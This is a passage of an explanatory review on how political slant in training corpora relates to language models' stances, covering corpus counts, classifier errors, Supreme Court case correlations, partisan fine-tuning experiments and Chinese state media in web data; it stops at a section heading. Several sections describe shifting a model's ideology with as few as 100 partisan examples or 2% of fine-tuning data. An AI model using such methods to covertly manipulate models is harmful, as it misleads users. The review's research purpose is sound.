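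Other filters could shift political slant in different directions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point to evidence that rules against "undesirable" content remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. To create FineWeb's educational subset, the company Hugging Face had a language model rate half a million snippets for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a small program to imitate the ratings, and kept text that scored at least 3. Just under a tenth of recent FineWeb text meets this threshold. One language model's ratings therefore influence which text later models are trained on.

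Ceron and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how stricter selection changes political text. An earlier version of their study traced political documents to their source websites in the data behind Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Counting only the 25 most common sources, the share of right-leaning documents that came from blogs rose from 17% in the broad pretraining corpus to 21% in the more selective midtraining corpus, while the share from established news outlets fell from 7% to 1%. Among left-leaning documents, the blog share fell from 12% to 7% and the news share rose from 11% to 14%. National Review, The Telegraph and The Spectator appeared in the broad corpus, while the right-leaning part of the selective corpus consisted almost entirely of blog posts, with the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia among the prominent sources. The left-leaning part of the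 selective corpus included Wikipedia.

The balance between the sides changed much less. There were 2.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the broad corpus and 3.1 in the selective one, while for Olmo 3 the ratio fell slightly. Stricter selection seems to have changed the kind of right-leaning text in the corpus more than the amount. The two corpora also draw on different sources, so the filter may not be the only cause. Still, a model whose conservative training text is mostly creationist articles and personal blogs could learn a poorer version of conservative ideas than one trained on National Review, and counting documents would not reveal the difference.

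### Counting left and right

The revised 2026 version of Ceron and colleagues' study covers three families of open models whose training texts don't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The corpora were too large for a language model to read in full, since 100,000 documents took about a day on one large graphics processor. The researchers therefore drew random samples, of about 200,000 documents from most corpora, giving every document the same chance of selection. They left out datasets of program code and removed text in other languages. To check the sampling, they drew two samples of different sizes from the Olmo 2 corpus and found that left-leaning documents made up 4.1% of one and 4.3% of the other.

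Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, policy positions and the choice of what to cover or omit. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document received the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. This rule catches more political documents than either model would alone, but it also mislabels more neutral documents as political.

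| Text | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 |
| SFT3 | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 6.29 |
| DPO3 | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 4.47 |

Political text is rare in all of these datasets. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining and midtraining corpora and 2.46% of those in the post-training data received a left or right label. The publishers' blocks cannot explain the gap in RefinedWeb or The Pile, because both corpora date from before August 2023.

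The post-training data have the most lopsided ratios, but these are also the hardest to interpret. Some of the most common topics in the political part of the data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect". These topics seem to consist of replies in which an assistant declines to endorse a stereotype, which a classifier could easily label as progressive. In preference data, a document's effect also depends on whether it was the better or the worse answer in its pair, so a surplus of left-leaning documents doesn't by itself show whether training moves the model left or right.

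The left-leaning and right-leaning documents differ in subject as well as in number. The left-leaning documents focus on minority rights, renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality, while the right-leaning ones focus on taxes, markets, Christianity, gun laws and abortion law. They also frame shared subjects differently. On climate, for instance, the right-leaning documents in Olmo 2's training text emphasized economic stability and expressed caution about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones emphasized urgency and scientific authority.

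All these figures count documents, although a model learns from tokens. A two-line comment counts as much in the table as a long essay. If right-leaning documents were on average twice as long as left-leaning ones, Dolma3 would contain slightly more right-leaning than left-leaning text. The study does not report average lengths.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Classification errors can change the ratio. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on articles from 94 of the most visited American news outlets in 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees had rated the articles on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and a third person settled disagreements. The classifier's precision, the share of articles it labelled left-leaning that really were, was 0.83, and its recall, the share of all left-leaning articles that it found, was 0.59. For right-leaning articles,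 precision was 0.80 and recall was 0.75. The classifier therefore missed a much larger share of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones, mostly by labelling them neutral.

Multiplying a count by the precision takes out the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the documents that the classifier missed:

corrected count = count × precision / recall.

Dolma3 has 177 documents labelled left-leaning for every 100 labelled right-leaning, a published ratio of 1.77. If the classifier performed as well on the corpus as on the news articles, correcting for its errors would give 177 × 0.83 / 0.59 = 249 left-leaning documents for every 100 × 0.80 / 0.75 = 107 right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 2.3.

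The classifier probably performs differently on the corpus than in the test, and precision is the main problem. Precision depends on how common political documents are, because false alarms come mostly from neutral ones. In the test, 61% of the articles leaned left or right, but only about one in twenty documents in the corpus gets either label. The corpus therefore has far more neutral documents per political one, which creates more chances for false alarms.

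The ratio is sensitive to small classifier errors. Suppose that 6,900 of 200,000 documents are labelled left and 3,900 right, which fits both Dolma3's ratio and the average share of political text. The gap is 3,000 documents, or 1.5% of the sample. A classifier could produce that whole gap by mislabelling neutral documents as left about 1.5 percentage points more often than as right. The single model used in the 2025 version of the study had a much larger imbalance on neutral news articles, labelling 14.1% of them as left and 5.5% as right.

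The imbalance in the corpora must be smaller than that, since so few documents get a political label. Most neutral web text is also easier to recognise than neutral political news. When Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only about 2% fell into a group about government and elections. A false gap of 1.5 points seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still change the ratio noticeably. Checking a few hundred of the labelled corpus documents by hand would show how many labels are right.

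The wording of the instructions may also cause errors. They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. Estate tax is the ordinary legal name, so even a factual page of tax advice contains a term the instructions treat as left-leaning. The instructions also define left and right by the viewpoints of American Democrats and Republicans, which fits British or Indian politics less well.

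As a further check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to the 94 news outlets from their test and found that left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma3, 85.9% in RefinedWeb and 79.9% in Dolmino3. This support is weaker than it appears because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) count as left-leaning. An outlet also gets that label if it published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, even if nearly all its articles were neutral. The method description also mentions restricting the check to documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. If so, the check isn't independent of the classifier.

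Rating outlets differently gives a different balance. Using Media Bias/Fact Check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that strongly partisan left-wing and right-wing sources had almost equal shares of FineWeb in 2020, at 18.9% and 19.3%, and that the right was ahead by 2025, at 24.8% to 22.4%. The two findings could both be correct, because much of the left's lead may come from large, established outlets such as The Guardian and HuffPost, the main sources of left-leaning documents in the Olmo 2 data, rather than from the most partisan sites. The measured lean of a corpus would then depend heavily on where the mainstream press is placed on the scale.

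### Stances on eight policies

A left or right label doesn't show which policies a document supports, so Ceron and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. They tested two models for this task on 200 hand-labelled documents per policy. Average precision was just under 0.8 for both models and lowest for law and order, at 0.69.

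The table shows, for The Pile and RefinedWeb, the percentage of documents taking a side that chose the one counted as left. These percentages are calculated from the study's counts of supporting and opposing documents.

| Policy | Left-leaning stance | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Support | 77% | 79% |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | Support | 75% | 76% |
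| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | Oppose | 73% | 74% |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | Oppose | 73% | 71% |
| Expanded social welfare state | Support | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | Support | 59% | 61% |
| Law and order | Oppose | 58% | 57% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 54% | 54% |

The left-leaning stance is in the majority on all eight policies, but only barely on migration. Dolma3, Dolmino3 and both sets of post-training data lean the same way on each policy. The lean is stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining corpora on five policies, including welfare, the environment and migration. It is stronger in the preference data than in the pretraining corpora on three.

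The models' answers mostly lean the same way as the training text. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 favour welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and oppose free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on migration. On law and order, where the text is fairly evenly divided, most of the models also have only a weak preference. The main exception is Pythia, which slightly favours restricting migration.

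Ceron and colleagues use a correlation to measure how closely the stances in the training text match those in the models' answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is between 0.91 and 0.96 for five combinations of Olmo 3 versions and their training data, 0.88 for Falcon 2 with RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia with The Pile. The average of all seven is 0.88. Pythia's figure is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and with only eight policies a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant.

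### Whether a model matches its own corpus

The average correlation of 0.88 is much weaker evidence than it appears that models absorb the politics of their own training text, partly because of how the policies are worded. Support is the left-leaning stance on four of the policies and the right-leaning stance on the other four. A text that leans left throughout will score high on the first four and low on the rest, and so will a model that leans left throughout. Their scores will then correlate even if the text and the model differ on which policies matter most.

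The proportions in the table show how large this effect is. If a model took the left-leaning side with equal strength on every policy, and so had learned nothing about the differences between policies, its stances would correlate at 0.90 with those in The Pile and at 0.91 with those in RefinedWeb. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, reaches 0.88. The correlation therefore mostly reflects that the text and the models both lean left. A stricter test would express every stance as left or right, then check whether a model leans furthest on the policies where its training text does.

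The corpora are also too similar for a good match to show which one a model's stances came from. Stances in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora have an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, so a model could match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. Comparing models with the other corpora would test this, but Ceron and colleagues report only the comparisons with each model's own corpus.

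Simple algebra fills part of the gap. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is a, and that corpus has a correlation of b with another one, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, and RefinedWeb correlates with The Pile at 0.997. Together, these figures imply that Falcon 2 correlates with The Pile at between 0.84 and 0.91, although it was not trained on The Pile. The same calculation puts the correlation between the base version of Olmo 3 and RefinedWeb at between 0.76 and 0.99, compared with 0.92 for Olmo 3 and its own training text, Dolma3.

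Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not establish a cause. None of the pretraining corpora they examined leans right, so a left-leaning model is unsurprising given its text. This is consistent with the text causing the lean, but also with all the models having acquired the same lean in some other way.

### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with corpora they were not trained on. Its questions come from a survey about 32 cases before the US Supreme Court, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For example, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban large religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question.

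The researchers asked eight models each question 30 times, five times in each of six wordings. To find the stances in five open corpora, they searched for documents containing keywords for each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5. In Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models, the search yielded between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of human readers, not far below the 0.76 between two humans.

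Across the 32 cases, the answers of two versions of Olmo correlated with the stances in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Both results are highly significant, and the stances in Dolma account for about 40% of the variation in the better matched model's answers. These correlations use more data points than those for the eight policies. The cases are also more specific, so a general lean to the left is less likely to produce a match by itself. It could still contribute, because some of the Court's decisions were liberal and others conservative.

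The other pairs make it doubtful that training on a particular corpus produces the match. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with all three of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, regardless of which they had trained on. These six include GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data are secret. The other two models, T0 and BLOOMZ, showed no significant correlation even with the corpora closest to their own training text. Xu and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ's result may be due to its training on many languages.

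The training text may still have an influence. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR contain similar stances, and GPT-4o's secret corpus probably draws heavily on the same web. The stances of GPT-4o and both versions of Olmo on these cases also matched the corpora significantly more closely than they matched the survey answers of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. Llama 3 70B's correlation with RedPajama (0.53) was not significantly higher than its correlation with Democrats (0.48).

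Xu and colleagues found no significant link between Olmo's answers and its post-training data. But they could have missed even a strong link, because only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the fine-tuning data and only 10 had them in the preference data.

Another weakness is that Llama rated the documents, and two versions of Llama 3 were also among the models tested. If Llama's ratings of ambiguous articles tend to be biased toward the opinions it expresses, the corpora's opinions will appear closer to Llama's than they are, and closer to those of other models with similar opinions. The same concern applies to the work of Ceron and colleagues, whose classifiers are also language models.

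### C4 and the case of economics

In *From Data to Model in Bias*, You, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the reader's politics. They studied C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl used for Google's T5, PaLM and LaMDA models, and had a language model judge documents on 15 political topics from the viewpoints of several imaginary readers. According to *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, the four readers combined left-wing or right-wing politics with support for or opposition to the policy at issue.

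In an example from the same summary, different readers gave one editorial on tax reform political scores from −0.2, slightly left of centre, to 0.6, clearly on the right. Their scores for whether it supported higher taxes ranged from −0.8 to 0.5. One right-wing reader took its criticism of loopholes as an argument for fairer taxes, and another took it as an attack on the tax code. Averaging the scores makes the result depend less on one reader's outlook, though it doesn't reveal a single true label.

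The researchers also used equivalence tests, which check whether the average lean is small enough to fall within a band set in advance as balanced, and so can provide positive evidence of balance. An ordinary significance test only tests whether the average lean differs from zero, and with enough documents even a trivial lean will be statistically significant.

On most of the 15 topics, documents in C4 tended to lean left and to support the topic. The left lean was strongest on social and cultural questions such as abortion, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced. OwnYourAI reports that 73% of the topics leaned left, which would be 11 of the 15, and that documents on the free market leaned right and supported it.

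Ceron and colleagues and *From Data to Model in Bias* both find that the open English-language corpora they examined lean left on most questions, and clearly so on civil rights and social issues. Xu and colleagues report no overall lean in the corpora they studied. On economics, Ceron and colleagues found that opposition to free-market policy was among the strongest stances in The Pile and RefinedWeb, with 73% and 74% of the documents that took a side, while C4 seems to lean the other way on a similar topic. On migration, The Pile and RefinedWeb are nearly even, but C4 leans strongly left, according to OwnYourAI. The corpora differ, but all three contain large amounts of ordinary web text, so the choice of topics and the way each study finds its documents probably explain part of the disagreement. A search for articles about "the free market" may find articles by its admirers, while a broad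 category that includes deregulation and privatisation also takes in articles by critics of those policies.

The evidence on models is weaker in this study than in the other two. *From Data to Model in Bias* presents its correlations as evidence that the corpus's lean can carry over into models' answers. OwnYourAI gives correlations with the stances in C4 of 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is significant, and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, which is not. The models' answers fell on the same side as the corpus on about 13 of the 15 topics for Llama and 12 for Gemma. But Meta and Google have not published the full training text of these models, so the result shows a resemblance to the web in general rather than to a known source. The correlations are also close to those for the Supreme Court cases and well below the 0.88 for the eight broad policies, so the match between models and web text looks moderate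 once the questions become more specific. Because the large English corpora are so similar, comparing more models of this kind would do little to show how a model trained on different text would answer.

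## Experiments that train models further on partisan text

The large English corpora are similar, so researchers run experiments in which they make the training text differ on purpose. They copy one trained model, use the same settings to train each copy further on text from a different political side, and ask all the copies the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would allow, the added text is the cause.

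Any further training changes a model somewhat, so a difference between a copy trained on partisan text and the original model doesn't prove that the text's politics caused it. Comparing a copy trained on left-leaning text with one trained on right-leaning text is safer. A copy trained on centrist or non-political text helps show how much of the change comes from the training itself.

### Six corpora and a 62-item test

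In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2023, Feng and colleagues assembled six corpora, with left, centre and right versions for both news and Reddit. They sorted the news using AllSides, an organisation that rates outlets by their politics. For Reddit, they used lists of left-leaning and right-leaning discussion boards, and took the centre corpus from boards that are not about politics. They also used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid creating hateful models. Each Reddit corpus had between 0.8 and 1 million posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens.

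The researchers trained copies of two models from 2019 on these corpora, for up to 20 passes. GPT-2 continues a text, like a modern chatbot's base model, while RoBERTa fills in missing words. The researchers then gave both models the political compass test, using a different method for each. For RoBERTa, they followed each of the 62 statements with a sentence containing a gap, "I ... with this statement". They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support", and separately those of words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and recorded the side with the larger total as the answer. A lead of more than 0.3 counted as strong agreement or disagreement. GPT-2 wrote replies, and a separate program classified their stance. Three annotators checked 110 model replies and found that 80 took a clear stance. The program classified about 97% of those correctly.

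Further training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most shifts were much smaller. Feng and colleagues suggest that a leaning from the original pretraining is hard to change.

The scoring method may exaggerate the larger shifts. If the "agree" words fall from 52% to 48% of the combined probability, the recorded answer flips from agreement to disagreement, although the model has barely changed. Agreement also counts as conservative on many of the social statements, such as the claim that abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is in danger. Training on text full of arguments could make the model more likely to fill the gap with "disagree" regardless of the statement, which would lower the social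 score without any change of stance.

For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by an average of 1.60 points and news by 0.64. News changed the economic score more, by 0.90 compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues think this is because people on social media mostly argue about social questions, while the news often covers the economy. The explanation is reasonable, but the averages are hard to interpret. A change of 6.00 from one of the three Reddit corpora would alone make the average size of the changes at least 2.00, so moves to the left and to the right presumably partly cancel out in the 1.60 figure. Such an average is a poor measure of how strongly each source affects a model.

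The researchers also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text, with more passes over it. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed but never came close to 10 or −10.

In another test, Feng and colleagues split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, which the researchers attribute to growing polarisation. However, the later Reddit corpora were also larger. The left-leaning one had 558,125 posts, compared with 237,525 from before the split. Contrary to the usual pattern, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the anti-establishment mood on the American right in those years.

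### From opinions to errors

To test whether the political slant measured by a questionnaire affects the work a model does, Feng and colleagues trained the original RoBERTa and its four left-leaning and right-leaning versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five learned from the same labelled examples, so they differed only in their earlier training on partisan text.

For hate speech, every partisan version's overall accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's on both datasets. For misinformation, accuracy fell more in the right-leaning versions than in the left-leaning ones. The original scored 88.8%, the left-leaning versions 88.6% (news) and 87.8% (Reddit), and the right-leaning versions 86.5% (news) and 86.0% (Reddit).

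The researchers then broke down the results by the group targeted by the hate speech and by news outlet. They conclude that left-leaning versions are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while right-leaning versions are better at detecting it against dominant groups. They also conclude that each is stricter about misinformation from the other side's media. The table averages their scores for ten target groups and ten outlets. The first column covers Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, Jews, Asian people, Latinos and women, and the second covers Christians, men and white people.

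| Text added to RoBERTa | Hate speech, minorities and women | Hate speech, dominant groups | Misinformation, left-leaning outlets | Misinformation, right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 89.9% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Right news | 89.0% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Left Reddit | 89.8% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Right Reddit | 88.5% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 91.0% |

The two news versions fit the conclusion on both tasks, but the Reddit versions don't. The version trained on right-leaning posts was worse at detecting hate speech against both sets of groups and slightly better on both sets of outlets. This is odd, since left-leaning Reddit produced the largest shift on the compass. A model's compass score may be a poor predictor of its errors on other tasks.

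Several of the outlet scores also rest on very few items. For National Review, three versions scored 96.30% and the fourth 92.59%, which fits 26 and 25 correct answers out of 27. The same calculation for the other outlets gives totals of about 607 items from left-leaning outlets and 222 from right-leaning ones. On those numbers, the version trained on right-leaning news correctly classified 7 more items from left-leaning outlets and 8 fewer from right-leaning outlets than the version trained on left-leaning news. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

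The version trained on right-leaning Reddit did worse than the left-leaning Reddit version at identifying hate speech against Black people because it raised more false alarms. Of the posts it flagged, 76.4% were hateful, compared with 80.8% for the left-leaning version. It caught about the same share of the hateful posts, 87.4% compared with 87.0%. The versions trained on news show the same pattern. Feng and colleagues give an example of a racist post that the right-leaning versions missed, but a moderation system built on those versions would mostly remove more harmless posts rather than leave more hateful ones online.

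As a remedy, the researchers propose combining the partisan models' predictions. This worked better than the best single partisan model on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Original RoBERTa | Average partisan version | Best partisan version | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first dataset | 88.7% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Hate speech, second dataset | 90.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
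| Misinformation | 88.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.9% |

The gain from combining the partisan models may have little to do with politics. Combining several separately trained models usually improves accuracy, because their random errors partly cancel out. A fair test would compare the partisan combination with one of equally many copies trained on non-political text. The reported scores are also overall scores, so they don't show whether the errors became more even across groups, which was the original concern. The method also takes more computation, and Feng and colleagues note that people may have to decide cases where the models disagree.

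### Partisan tweets and partisan headlines

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) had used a similar design a year earlier in *CommunityLM*, but to study attitudes to people and groups rather than the policies and values the compass covers. They identified committed partisans on Twitter by the politicians each user followed. Democrats had to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and Republicans had to follow at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets from each side.

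Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive or negative the completions were. The researchers compared these scores with an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 Americans rated 16 public figures and 14 groups and institutions. The scores correctly predicted which party's supporters felt more warmly about each name 97.3% of the time, or for about 29 of the 30. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right 70% of the time.

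The copies differed most visibly on the names of individuals, such as Anthony Fauci, a leading American public health official during the Covid-19 pandemic. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic copy gave "hero" a probability of 10.4%, and the Republican copy gave it 2.1%. The Republican copy's most likely next word was "liar", at 3.0%. The copies had learned these opposite associations from tweets written over about fifteen months.

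This is good evidence that the tone of a text carries over to the names in it, but much of the output was close to copying. Ignoring capitalization, 65% of the Republican copy's completions and 70% of the Democratic copy's appeared word for word in the training tweets. Searching the tweets for each surname and averaging their sentiment gave correct predictions for 28 of the 30 names. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt, falling to 85% when the prompt was the name alone.

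A larger model, GPT-3 Curie, did equally well at 28 names without any partisan training when the prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Its pretraining had evidently included both parties' opinions. Further training may not need to teach such a model many new opinions. It could mainly change which existing opinions the model expresses when the prompt names no party.

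In *Qbias*, Haak and Schaer (2023) tested which part of a news article has the strongest effect on a model trained on it. They gathered 21,747 articles from AllSides and trained pairs of DistilBERT models, which are small models related to RoBERTa, one on left-leaning news and one on right-leaning news. Some pairs were trained only on headlines, some only on the body of the articles, and some on both. The models then filled in a missing word in 100 search queries on political topics. The researchers compared the top ten predictions within each pair using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two experts also judged how many of the models' completions of ten provocative sentences were politically biased.

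| Training text | Overlap between left and right models | Biased completions |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines only | 0.54 to 0.58 | 33% to 50% |
| Article text only | 0.72 to 0.77 | 14% to 28% |
| Both | 0.68 to 0.77 | 10% to 23% |

Training on headlines made the models differ most, even though headlines contain far fewer words. The right-leaning model completed "Donald Trump is a" with "hero" and the left-leaning one with "fraud". Haak and Schaer suggest that articles often quote people with whom the writer disagrees, which makes the slant less clear, while headlines are condensed and written to catch attention. Another possible reason is that headlines are short, like the search queries and sentences in the test, so the models may have had more practice with text of that form. Raising the number of passes from 6 to 20 did not make the models differ more, much as extra passes had not made RoBERTa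 extreme.

### Larger models and question-and-answer data

These three experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. *CommunityLM* used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while even small chatbots now have billions. Most of the newer experiments on larger models instead train on questions paired with partisan answers, which makes them supervised fine-tuning rather than further pretraining.

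Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on partisan text in two forms, raw posts and pairs of instructions and answers. The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the left-leaning posts from Democratic boards on Reddit. Training on raw posts moved the models' political compass scores only weakly. The researchers then had a larger model write an instruction for each post, so that the post became the answer. Training on these pairs moved the models clearly towards the intended side. A chatbot has already learned to respond to requests in a particular format, and posts without that format may have less influence on its responses. If so, opinions that have little effect on a chatbot as raw text may have a stronger effect as example answers.

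Training on a small number of partisan answers can shift a model's political slant. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 answers from one side about one topic, and the models shifted on the other topics too. GPT-3.5, for example, leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. As few as 100 examples produced a shift, and so did a dataset in which only 2% of the examples were partisan. Larger models shifted more than smaller ones. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) found that fine-tuning could also move models to positions along a spectrum from progressive left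 to conservative right.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the original left-centre-right design. The researchers wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose, and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. Using the same questions kept the topics identical across the sets, whereas left-leaning and right-leaning news differ in topic. On subjects absent from the training, such as criminal justice and the environment, the left-trained copy moved 0.17 to the left and the right-trained copy 0.19 to the right, on a scale scored by a judging model. Answers to neutral questions, such as those about jigsaw puzzles, barely moved. Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, shifted in the same directions but only by 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to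 the right.

The copy trained on balanced text ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. If the original model leans left, text that treats both sides equally can pull it rightwards. Without a balanced copy for comparison, a researcher might wrongly attribute all of the rightward movement in a copy trained on right-leaning text to conservative arguments.

Some of the effect doesn't depend on political content. Graham and colleagues also trained models on answers about music, written in the style of either a working-class conservative who prefers country or a progressive who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. The models' answers about politics moved in the corresponding direction. Counting the political documents in a corpus would miss such text because it mentions no policy. Tone also mattered, since rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual style weakened their effect.

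In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarisation. Each model received two compass scores, so there were 32 comparisons with the original models for each kind of text. The score changed significantly in 24 of them after political text and in 26 after neutral text. Studies that rely on the compass therefore can't treat a shift in score, by itself, as evidence that a model has picked up political views from its training text.

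This weakens the comparisons between RoBERTa and its partisan versions, including the move from 2.97 to −3.03. It matters less for the finding that left-leaning and right-leaning text push models in different directions. Kamal and colleagues sorted their datasets into political and neutral, not left and right, so they did not test direction. The experiments on GPT-4.1 tested both kinds of partisan text and found opposite shifts, on multiple-choice questions as well as on answers scored by a judging model.

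### How added text differs from ordinary pretraining

All these experiments add the partisan text last and in concentrated form. In ordinary pretraining, political documents are mixed in with everything else, and they make up about one in twenty documents in the open corpora. A model trained only on partisan text at the end may shift more than it would if the same text were scattered through its original corpus. But the original corpus is vastly larger and shapes the model from the start, so its political balance could matter more than a late addition. Both possibilities are hard to rule out without training models from scratch on different mixes.

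Diluting slanted examples with other data can weaken a model's political shift without removing it. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning copy remained significantly shifted in only 2 of 10 subject areas. Chen and colleagues still found an effect when their slanted examples made up 2% of the data. Those examples were openly about contested political topics, which may explain why the effect survived so much more dilution. Both results come from fine-tuning, so they can't be applied directly to web pages in a pretraining corpus.

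Another weakness is that Feng and colleagues labelled news by outlet, so a football report from a left-leaning paper counted as left-leaning text. If many articles in the left and right corpora were neutral, the experiment probably understates the effect of strongly partisan text. The outlets also differ in subject matter and style, and either could cause a shift in the models' political leanings. Researchers could separate these effects from the effect of slant by training the models on articles about the same events, each labelled individually for slant. They can also apply the experiment's design to other kinds of text, such as Chinese state-coordinated media.

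## Chinese state media traced from newspapers to chatbot answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues ran such an experiment as one of six linked studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. Their work is the fullest attempt so far to trace state-coordinated media from newspapers through web pages, training corpora and models to answers. State-coordinated media is news that the Chinese government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it.

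The researchers collected this text from two sources. The first was a set of about 530,000 articles that ran in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. An earlier project had identified them as probably coming from scripts that China's central authorities, mainly the Communist Party's Publicity Department, send newspapers to print. The second was a set of 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political doctrine and shows them approved news.

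### State text on ordinary websites

The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that draws on Common Crawl and has about 189 million Chinese documents. They scored each document from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) on how much its five-word sequences overlapped with those in the state-coordinated articles, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two people checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other judged that this was true of 95%.

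About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Documents that mention football or the weather matched at roughly the same rate. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. These higher rates matter more than the overall rate, because a model's answer to a question about Xi Jinping probably depends most on text that mentions him.

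Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The comparison is uneven because it counts any page that repeats state text but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed every known state outlet from a corpus would leave most of this text in place. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, often because official phrasing has become the standard way to write about a subject. UC San Diego's press release *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes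 how such phrasing recirculates until it blends in with the rest of the web. A match doesn't prove that a page supports the government, because a critical article that quotes an official statement at length could also match.

### Phrases that commercial models can finish

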